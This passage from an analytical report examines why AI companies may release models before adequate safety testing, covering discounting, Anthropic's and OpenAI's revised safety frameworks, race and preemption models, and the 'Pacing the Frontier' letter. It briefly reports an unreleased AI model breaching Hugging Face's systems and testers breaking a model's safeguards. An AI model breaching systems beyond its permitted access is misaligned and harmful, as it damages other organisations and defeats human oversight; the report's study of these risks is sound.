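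Steep discounting of the near future can also be rational. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, Sozou (1998) considers a future payoff that something may prevent. If the yearly risk is known and constant, the payoff's weight should fall exponentially with delay. If the risk is unknown, the weight should be averaged over the possible risks. When these follow an exponential distribution with mean *h*, the average chance that the payoff survives *t* years is 1/(1 + *ht*), the hyperbolic formula. Each further year of delay reduces the weight by a smaller proportion, because a payoff that has survived that long probably faced a low risk.

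An AI company might reason like this about its own survival, but if it does so consistently, it will not break its promises, because it learns from having survived. Suppose that *h* = 0.5 and that a pause next year would cost $1 billion and avoid $1.8 billion of harm two years later. Today the harm, three years away, has a weight of 0.4 and the pause has a weight of 0.67, so the pause is worth 0.72 − 0.67, or about +$0.05 billion. After surviving the year, the company should think its risk is lower than it had feared, which raises the right weight for a two-year delay to 0.6. The pause is now worth 1.08 − 1, or +$0.08 billion, so the company keeps its promise. It would break the promise only if it ignored having survived and kept using the earlier weight of 0.5 for a two-year delay.

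Sozou's argument can therefore explain why a company discounts the next few years steeply, but not why it reverses its decisions without new information. It also justifies discounting only from the company's point of view, because the people harmed will suffer just as much if the company no longer exists.

### Estimates of excess discounting

Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, asked the heads of large American companies what return they required from new investments. The average answer was 12.2% a year after inflation, whereas American shares had historically returned about 7%. Haldane and Davies (2011), in *The Short Long*, estimated from British and American share prices that investors valued profits five years away as if they were at least eight years away, and profits ten years away as if they were sixteen.

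Both estimates imply a much milder problem than β = 0.5. If the proper rate is 7% and a company uses 12.2%, harm five years away gets about 79% of the weight it should. If the proper rate is 10% and the company treats five years as eight, it gets about 75%. In the release-date example, the company that pays for a fifth of the harm would then test for 4 to 5 weeks instead of 7. If the harm were ten years away and the company treated ten years as sixteen, it would test for about 1 week.

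For harm five years away, excess discounting of this size shortens the delay by about 3 weeks, while paying for only a fifth of the harm shortens it by 16. In this example, the harm that falls on others matters far more than impatience, though either could lead a company already close to skipping the tests to skip them.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the estimates measure impatience. Managers may demand a high return because they know that staff exaggerate the benefits of the projects they propose, or because the company has more good projects than people to run them. A required return of 12.2% would then be sensible. Haldane and Davies had to assume what profits investors expected. If investors expected less, their caution would look like impatience. Haldane and Davies's estimates also concern investors, not the managers who choose release dates.

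Neither study provides evidence of reversals. The figures from Haldane and Davies suggest the opposite, because investors seem to treat five years and ten years as longer than they are by the same proportion, as they would if they discounted at a steady rate of about 16% instead of 10%. Both studies also predate today's AI companies, which spend heavily on computing capacity that will take years to pay for itself. A company that ignored the future in general would not do that. An AI company might still take future profit seriously and neglect future harm, but discounting alone would not explain this. It would also depend on whose future the company cares about.

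### What would a broken promise look like?

Safety frameworks offer a more direct test because companies write them before the costs arrive and revise them in public. A company that weakens a promise may be giving later harm too little weight, but it may also have learned that the danger is smaller than it thought or that the safeguards cost more. Or its rivals may have caught up, so that a pause would now lose it more customers. These three explanations lead to different expectations.

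| Explanation | When the company weakens the promise | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | As the cost comes close | Estimates of danger and cost hardly change; the company readily makes new promises for later dates |
| New information | After tests or experience change its estimates | The company can point to the findings, and some findings lead it to tighten its rules |
| Changed competitive position | After rivals catch up or drop their safeguards | The company still offers to wait if rivals do the same, or if it is well ahead |

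### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

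Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and customers would keep the models they already had during one. This should have lowered the cost of pausing, which would help a present-biased organisation keep its word, though Anthropic did not state how much money it would set aside.

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that the danger from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. But the board could change the policy at any time, as long as it first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent Anthropic's public purpose.

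By May 2025, Anthropic had changed its position on rivals. In a footnote to version 2.2, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the American government to act. Anthropic still promised to pause training, but that promise now depended partly on what other developers did.

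Anthropic made two smaller changes that spring, just before a deadline. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. According to its policy's change log, it dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards that month.

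Present bias would predict this timing, but Anthropic gave other reasons. It said that capability thresholds do not arrive in neat groups, so tying each level to the next added needless complexity. It also argued that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them. These arguments may be right, but Anthropic could have made most of them in 2023, so they are weak evidence that it had learned something new.

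Anthropic did keep much of the level 3 promise, though. It built classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content) and switched on the safeguards before it had firm evidence that its models needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this work involved many teams with other priorities and would not have reached the same standard without the policy. A company that gave the present far too much weight would have been more likely to wait for proof of danger.

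### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

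Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and one company alone might find it impossible to achieve the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The ambiguity looks like genuine new information. Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In 2023 the company had expected to have clear evidence to show governments when a model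 reached a threshold, but experience had shown otherwise.

The difficulty of the safeguards was less of a surprise. Anthropic had recognised from the start that some later requirements would probably be difficult or impossible to meet alone, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. It had also consulted the people who wrote the RAND report while drafting the 2023 policy. By 2026, even the lack of government help was "not a very recent update", according to Karnofsky, who says the main reason for the rewrite was to correct flaws in the original design.

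In the policy, Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the change. It fears that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change because of what it expected rivals to do. Its new commitments fit this explanation, because they apply when Anthropic is far ahead or when its rivals are equally careful.

Present bias explains the rewrite less well than it first appears. In the pledge example, the company changes its mind only when the pause falls due. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Present bias alone would suggest keeping such a distant promise and avoiding immediate work. Anthropic instead gave up the promise early and took on work that started immediately, including public reports on the risks of its models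 every three to six months.

However, the old promise was already causing problems. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell below the thresholds, since admitting otherwise could have forced a damaging pause. He thinks Anthropic made no unreasonable calls but wanted to remove the pressure. Because the thresholds were so vague, Anthropic might have had to pause at any time. Present bias could still be part of the explanation if "now" means a period of a year or two.

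Karnofsky's account also suggests that there may have been no firm plan to reverse. He helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says that a voluntary pause was never a central goal. He wanted companies to agree on what safety would require, start working towards it and "figure something out" later if regulation did not arrive. If Anthropic's leaders thought the same, they never intended an unconditional pause, so removing it from the policy did not mean that their preferences had changed. But Anthropic had used the word "commit", and GovAI also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

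The rewrite did not rule out pauses. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might hold back a model in cases its specific commitments did not cover, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It later announced the November pause, when no general promise to pause was in force. This suggests that the company was still willing to accept an immediate cost without the promise, although one pause can't show how often it would have paused under the old rules.

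### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a living document. The framework's risk levels were low, medium, high and critical. Under its rules, OpenAI could not sell a model that was still rated high or critical after safeguards, and could not further develop one that was still rated critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High capability restricts only a model's release, but if a model has Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough. The company also added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards.

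To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival's release has happened and judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. The condition on overall risk is also easier to satisfy once a rival has raised the danger, since one more unsafe model may then seem to add little risk.

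The clause addresses competition, but OpenAI did not name a rival that had made such a release. It gave broader reasons for the new framework, including more frequent launches, a growing number of developers and lessons from its own experience. It also said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. OpenAI was therefore making its rules more flexible just as they were about to become harder to follow. That timing fits present bias as well as competition. It may also reflect that people often work out detailed rules only when they need them.

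On 18 August 2026, eleven days after determining that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced the next revision, saying it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by Astra's capabilities and by another unreleased model's breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went on sale two days later with stronger protections.

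OpenAI had stated in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, so a revision at that point was part of the plan, even though the dates alone make it look as if the company changed a rule as soon as it became burdensome. However, the update was still unfinished when OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the threshold.

New information better explains the changes OpenAI announced in August. A model had broken into another company's systems, and tests of Astra had given worrying results. The changes also made OpenAI's rules stricter. The company required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, extended its monitoring and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It did not cite a rival's release or invoke the 2025 clause. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "a good time to slow down", according to The Next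 Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The halt was only partial. Some Astra training continued under the new security rules while many other tasks waited. Whether this satisfied the 2025 rule depends on whether those security rules counted as safeguards of a Critical standard, and on whether a model only suspected of being Critical required a halt. OpenAI had left both questions to its own judgment. It could use the rewrite to settle them strictly or to make the next halt easier to avoid, so the August announcement alone doesn't show whether the company's commitments are getting stricter or weaker.

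### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be the companies' own estimates from the time of each promise and each revision. If Anthropic's estimates of the cost of a pause and the harm it would prevent hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, new information could explain little of the rewrite. If the expected cost rose because rivals had come closer, competition would explain more. Board papers and internal forecasts might contain these figures, but neither company has published them.

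Estimates written before the decision would be more useful than explanations given afterwards, because a company that wants to release a model can nearly always find a new fact that seems to justify the release. It would help if companies recorded in advance which test results would lead them to tighten a rule and which would allow them to relax it. A company that changes its rules because of what it learns should sometimes have to tighten them.

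Anthropic's new commitments could help test whether competition or present bias better explains its release decisions. If it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model and delays the release, as it has promised, this would support its claim that rivals were the obstacle. If it weakens the promise just as the lead appears, present bias would be a more likely explanation than competition. However, Anthropic itself judges whether it has a clear lead, so it could avoid the test by deciding that a competitor is close behind.

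Goals with deadlines allow a simpler test. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it grades itself on, and says it will try not to lower them merely because it can't meet them. Researchers could compare similar goals with near and distant deadlines. If the company regularly drops near ones while adding distant ones, that would suggest present bias. Researchers would also need to check for overoptimism, since people who underestimate how long work takes miss deadlines too. When it falls behind, an overoptimistic company would probably add staff or time, while a present-biased one would be more likely to cut the work.

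A company's willingness to bind itself could also indicate why it might break a safety promise. Suppose an AI company were offered a contract that made it forfeit a large sum if it released a model without the safeguards it had promised. A company that knew it was present-biased should welcome the contract while the release was still far off. A company worried about losing ground to rivals should sign if they did too. One that expected to learn more should ask for exceptions tied to specific findings. A company that had promised safeguards only to win goodwill, and never intended to keep its promise, should refuse any version that would cost it money.

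## How much of the haste comes from competition?

In the release-date example, the company that pays for a fifth of the harm tests its model for about 7 weeks. Suppose a rival's imminent launch doubles the company's cost of delay from $100 million to $200 million a week but doesn't change how the company values harm. Testing at first lowers its expected bill for harm by only $200 million a week, so even the first week no longer saves more than it costs, and the best delay falls to zero.

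A company that pays for all the harm would also cut its testing from 23 weeks to 16. For society as a whole, 23 weeks of testing would still be best, because most of the extra $100 million is profit that moves to the rival. Competition can therefore make even a patient, fully liable company release too early.

### Why neither company can wait

Economists call this kind of race a preemption game, in which each player gains by acting just before the other. Qi applies it to two AI companies. In Qi's example, a model's quality after *t* years of development is 1 − e^(−t), which approaches 1. The first company to release takes 70% of the market and the second takes 30%. Both discount future income at 10% a year.

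The table shows what each position is worth if, for illustration, a perfect model sold to the whole market today would earn $10 billion.

| Date of first release | Quality of that model | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 years | 91% | $5.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1.00 year | 63% | $4.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 0.38 years | 32% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 0.20 years | 18% | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |

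A company without rivals would release after 2.40 years. If two companies agreed on that date, each would earn about $3.6 billion. But either could release a day earlier and earn $5.0 billion, so the other would plan to release a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops only at 0.38 years, when releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. Neither company can credibly promise to wait longer, because it would earn more by breaking the promise.

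In this example, release would be best for society at 2.64 years, so competition accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap and harm to outsiders for the rest. That split depends on the chosen numbers. If the first company took only 55% of the market, the first release would come at about 1.05 years under Qi's formula. With three companies and a 70% share for the first, it would come at 0.17 years.

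The example probably exaggerates the pressure to race. The leader keeps 70% of the market even after a rival releases a model almost three times as good, which is unlikely if customers can switch. Qi also assumes that a better model is always a safer one, though a more capable model can do more damage.

### Would a compulsory waiting period help?

A government could make every company wait a fixed time between announcing that a model is finished and selling it. Qi argues that this would backfire if development had to stop at the announcement, because companies would announce earlier to keep their place among competitors, and customers would get a worse model on the same date. With a wait of 0.19 years, the announcement would move from 0.38 to 0.19 years, and quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

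This conclusion does not follow from Qi's equations. A mandatory wait delays income for both the leader and the follower, so it reduces both payoffs by the same percentage, and the payoffs are still equal at 0.38 years. Companies would announce a model when they would otherwise have released it, then start selling it 0.19 years later with its quality unchanged. The wait would improve safety only if reviewers used it to find faults and could require companies to fix them.

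The assumption that development stops during the review is also doubtful. Qi compares the review to drug approval, where a company can't change the formula halfway through. AI companies can keep changing their safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after British testers broke them. If work continues during the wait, a company can announce 0.19 years early and release the same model on the original date. A short, predictable wait may therefore do little good or harm unless the rule defines what counts as finished.

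Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which a company can't meet by announcing early. But regulators would need a reliable way to measure safety, and current tests don't provide one.

### Why similar models make the race worse

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add uncertainty about whether a model is safe. Two companies have each finished a model, which is unsafe with probability λ. A safe model earns a profit in each of two periods. An unsafe model causes a disaster when it goes on sale. The disaster costs society *D*, of which the company pays *L*, so its share of the harm is *L*/*D*.

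Each company can release its model in the first period, learn for certain whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it is not. Or it can test the model first and decide in the second period whether to release it. The tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they detect an unsafe one only with probability β. The correlation between the two models' risks is ρ, which ranges from 0 if the risks are unrelated to 1 if the models are always both safe or both unsafe. A company that releases a safe model before its rival keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the rival enters.

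As in the release formula, a company without rivals chooses the right time if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. Choi and colleagues find that competition can still lead companies to release too early, even if a court or regulator sets liability to make these shares equal.

The simplest case has perfect tests, so early release teaches the companies nothing. If a sole seller would earn 1 per period from a safe model, releasing in the first period has an immediate value of:

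E = (1 − λ) − λL

If this is negative, the two companies together do best by waiting. But releasing alone also brings a first-mover gain in the second period:

P = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

Here δ is the weight on the second period, and (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the probability that both models are safe. If *P* is larger than the immediate loss, each company releases early regardless of what the other does.

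Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion, and the chance that a model is unsafe is 55%. The first mover keeps 80% of the market, and both periods count equally. A company that releases early on its own can then expect to lose $100 million immediately. If one model's safety is unrelated to the other's, both are safe 20% of the time, and the first mover gains about $61 million. A company whose rival waits would therefore lose $39 million by releasing early, so it waits too. If the rival releases early, the two share the market and the immediate loss, so releasing as well costs the company $50 million but avoids losing $61 million to the rival's head start. Each company does best by copying the other. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release early, a race driven by fear of missing out.

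If the correlation is 0.8 instead, both models are safe 40% of the time and the first-mover gain rises to about $120 million. Each company now releases early even if its rival waits, and their combined expected loss is $100 million. Similar risks make the race worse because a company with a safe model is more likely to face a rival with a safe model, and less likely to see that rival drop out on its own, so a head start is worth more.

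AI companies use similar methods, so their models may well share faults. But nobody has measured ρ for the leading models, and it probably differs between dangers.

### Waiting for the rival to go first

Similarity between models can also make companies wait. If two models share the same faults and tests are imperfect, a company can learn about its own model from a rival's launch without taking the risk itself. The next table uses the formulas from Choi and colleagues. It assumes a 59% chance that both models are unsafe, tests that detect 80% of unsafe models, and a 60% market share for the first mover. The other figures are as before.

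| | Rival releases first period | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases first period | $115 million | $66 million |
| Company waits | $164 million | $99 million |

Each company earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival's model proves safe, the company can enter without risk and take 40% of the market. If the model causes a disaster, the company loses nothing. Both therefore wait and earn $99 million each, although they would earn $115 million each if both released.

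Choi and colleagues broadly find that two companies race when the risk is moderate and the first-mover advantage is large, and free-ride when the risk is higher. At very high risk, neither releases early. They call the free-riding insufficient entry, but they measure it against the companies' joint profit. If much of the harm would fall on outsiders, the public may be better off when both companies wait.

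Free-riding on a rival's launch works only if the launch reveals the danger quickly. A company learns little from a few weeks of its rival's sales about harm that takes years to appear. Outsiders would also find free-riding hard to recognise, because a company that waits for its rival to take the risk looks like one that waits out of caution.

### Racing towards a shared danger

Other models concern the speed of development, and many include a catastrophe that would hurt every company. These models began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which showed how the reward for finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

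*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends the idea to a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more companies enter. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, companies may keep racing even when they expect winning to be worth less than nothing. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

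The study also finds that a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down, leaving all of them better off. A company might therefore support rules for the whole industry out of self-interest.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when companies would slow down without rules. In their model, two companies choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

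If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they slow down out of self-interest. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each expects of the other. Starting level with safety knowledge, they gain from slowing down together only if:

effective yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (yearly profit growth when both race)

For example, if racing raises both companies' profits by 8% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the risk must be at least 4% a year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. At 1% a year, companies that cared only about profit would gain more by racing in this example, though companies that also cared about other people might not.

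Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until release, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Splitting up the motive to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the race comes from competition. (Gan is a different person from Gans, who studied learning from use.) The calculation covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable.

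Gan compares the race with a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, then removes two causes of haste one at a time. These are the contest for commercial leadership and shared hazard, which means that each company counts only a third of the catastrophe risk its speed creates. The 37 months in the table come from applying Gan's formula to the research share.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
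|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of its risk | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each counts all its risk | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. If the companies already count all their own risk, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The two figures average 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores most of its risk responds more strongly to the prize.

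The figures also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the catastrophe risk in Gan is 25% instead of 75%, the race explains 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%.

Gan also calculates how much a month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, for a racing company to accept it. The required reduction is about 8.3% a month: 0.25% for ordinary discounting, 0.5% for risk imposed on the other companies, and 7.5% for competition. Under a rule that applied to every company, 0.25% would be enough.

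These numbers don't show that competition causes most of the haste at real companies. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. Any haste from present bias or organisational routine would therefore count as competition. With ordinary impatience, such as a discount rate of 12% a year instead of Gan's 3%, the contest would need to supply about 5.3% a month instead of 7.5%. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

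The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Gan is less optimistic about leading by example than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less.

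Companies respond to more safety work by racing faster, which offsets some of its benefit. If each company spent 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but not to any limit on speed.

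### "Code red" and the launches of November 2025

According to Qi, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources from planned products to speed up its response.

Qi presents this as an example of the race, and it is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's plans. But it doesn't fit Qi's preemption game, in which a company that has already lost the lead has no reason to hurry and waits until 2.40 years. The simpler explanation at the start of this section fits better. When a rival has a strong product, a company loses more with each week it goes without an answer to it.

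Qi also points to a cluster of launches in November 2025. OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.1 between the 12th and the 24th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Qi says the game predicts exactly this, but the payoffs don't support that. If both companies in the example released after 0.38 years, each would earn about $1.5 billion, while either could earn $2.1 billion by waiting, so the game should produce one early release and one late one.

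A rising cost of delay can explain clusters of releases more easily. Suppose the company that pays for a fifth of the harm learns that its rival will launch in three weeks, and that its own cost of delay will then double. Until the launch, each extra week of testing saves the company more than the $100 million it costs. By the end of week three, testing lowers its expected bill for harm by only $148 million a week, while waiting now costs $200 million. The company therefore releases on the same day as its rival, after three weeks of tests instead of seven.

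The cluster could also be a coincidence. Companies that frequently release models will sometimes do so in the same fortnight, and four launches aren't enough to tell. A better test would compare the spacing of launches over several years with the spacing expected by chance.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

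The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and 267 of the signatories were anonymous. By September there were more than 1,300. In an early count using employee numbers from LinkedIn, Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed.

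Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But the letter commits nobody to slow down, even if every rival does. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, which people could support while disagreeing about whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

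Anthropic said in June that it would not pause alone because doing so would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs, according to Quartz (2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this position. When companies manage to slow down, the leader pauses and loses its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it draws level. But if the danger is great enough, the leader pauses even without an agreement, because going further ahead would risk its own future profits.

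In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best. Amodei's argument could still be right, but support from companies that are behind is more informative than support from the leader. Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

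In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles included a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic announced its own pause the same month.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. Three days after it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company rushed by competition might well release a model and then ask for limits on everyone, but so might a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. If competition is the reason, the company should welcome binding rules when lawmakers propose them.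 Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticized OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. This counts somewhat against the competition explanation, although requiring audits is different from limiting the speed of development, and a company could have other objections to a particular bill.

Companies and governments have also each asked others to act first. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers responsible for AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China wouldn't.

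### Competition or an excuse?

None of these models estimates the first-mover advantage from sales data, even though all their results depend on it. Companies could estimate it by counting how many customers left after rivals released competing products and how many returned.

The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker that calculates its best release date, so they can't show whether a real company hurried because of a rival or because someone had already booked the launch event. A company that wrongly expects a rival to launch next week will hurry just as much as if the launch were real, and its early release may then make the rival hurry.

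Companies' internal records could help to separate competition from causes inside the company. If competition drives the haste, companies would shorten their tests when they expect a rival to launch soon and lengthen them again if the rival's launch is delayed. If tests are just as short when no rival is about to launch, the cause is more likely to be internal.

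## What do quarterly targets and deadlines do to safety in other industries?

AI companies keep most records of their release decisions private, but regulators in older industries have counted injuries, emissions and dangerous drugs for decades. Researchers can use those counts to check whether safety suffers when an organisation is trying to meet a target or deadline. The evidence covers companies under pressure from investors and government agencies that have deadlines but no profits or competitors.

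### Why managers cut too much even when investors know it

eBay's profit per share for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below what stock analysts had forecast, and its share price fell 22%. A drop like that gives managers a reason to cut spending to meet a forecast. Investors know that managers do this, so it is less clear why they would reward the cuts. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers can be stuck making such cuts even when investors aren't fooled by them.

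In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year. Investors see only total profit and use it to predict later profits. Suppose a company would earn $100 million every year without this shifting, and investors expect its manager to add $10 million each year at a cost of $12 million the next. The company reports $98 million (100 + 10 − 12). Investors add back the $2 million and value the company correctly.

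If the manager stops, the company reports $88 million this year because it is paying for last year's boost. Investors add their usual $2 million and conclude that natural profit has fallen to $90 million. If they expect a fifth of that fall to be permanent and discount future profits at 10%, they cut the company's value by $20 million. Next year's results will be better, but that doesn't help a manager who has to sell shares or fight off a takeover before then.

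The manager therefore keeps borrowing from next year until another dollar of profit today would cost:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here *b* is the amount borrowed, *r* is the discount rate, π is the fraction of the manager's shares that will be sold at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current profit when they predict later profit. At a discount rate of 10%, a manager who will sell no shares borrows until a dollar today costs $1.10 next year, which is the right place to stop. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.2, the manager keeps borrowing until a dollar today costs about $1.47 next year, and so turns down any hidden investment that would return less than 47%. These values of π and α are illustrative and probably too high, since the executives in Poterba and Summers's survey said they required a return of about 12%.

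The argument applies only to spending that investors can't see. A new factory appears in the accounts, so a manager gains little by cancelling it, but the cost of careful checking is hidden in general expenses. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a chipmaker that invested in young technology firms whose losses did not count against its own profits. In 1985 a change in accounting rules made it report those losses. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while spending on its own research kept growing. The theory predicts this response, though one company's example can't prove it.

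The economist Michael Jensen thought that managers who cared about the share price would invest for the long term, because share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that managers who demand very high returns announce only their best projects. Investors welcome those whether or not the company has rejected many other good projects.

### What executives say they would do

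For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They asked those surveyed what their company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value.

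On another question, about how much value their company would sacrifice "to avoid a bumpy earnings path", 22% of executives answered none, 52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. Two-thirds of the 78% who answered that their company would sacrifice some value chose a small amount, though people often quote the 78% as the share of executives who sacrifice long-term value. Both questions were about what companies would do, not what they had done.

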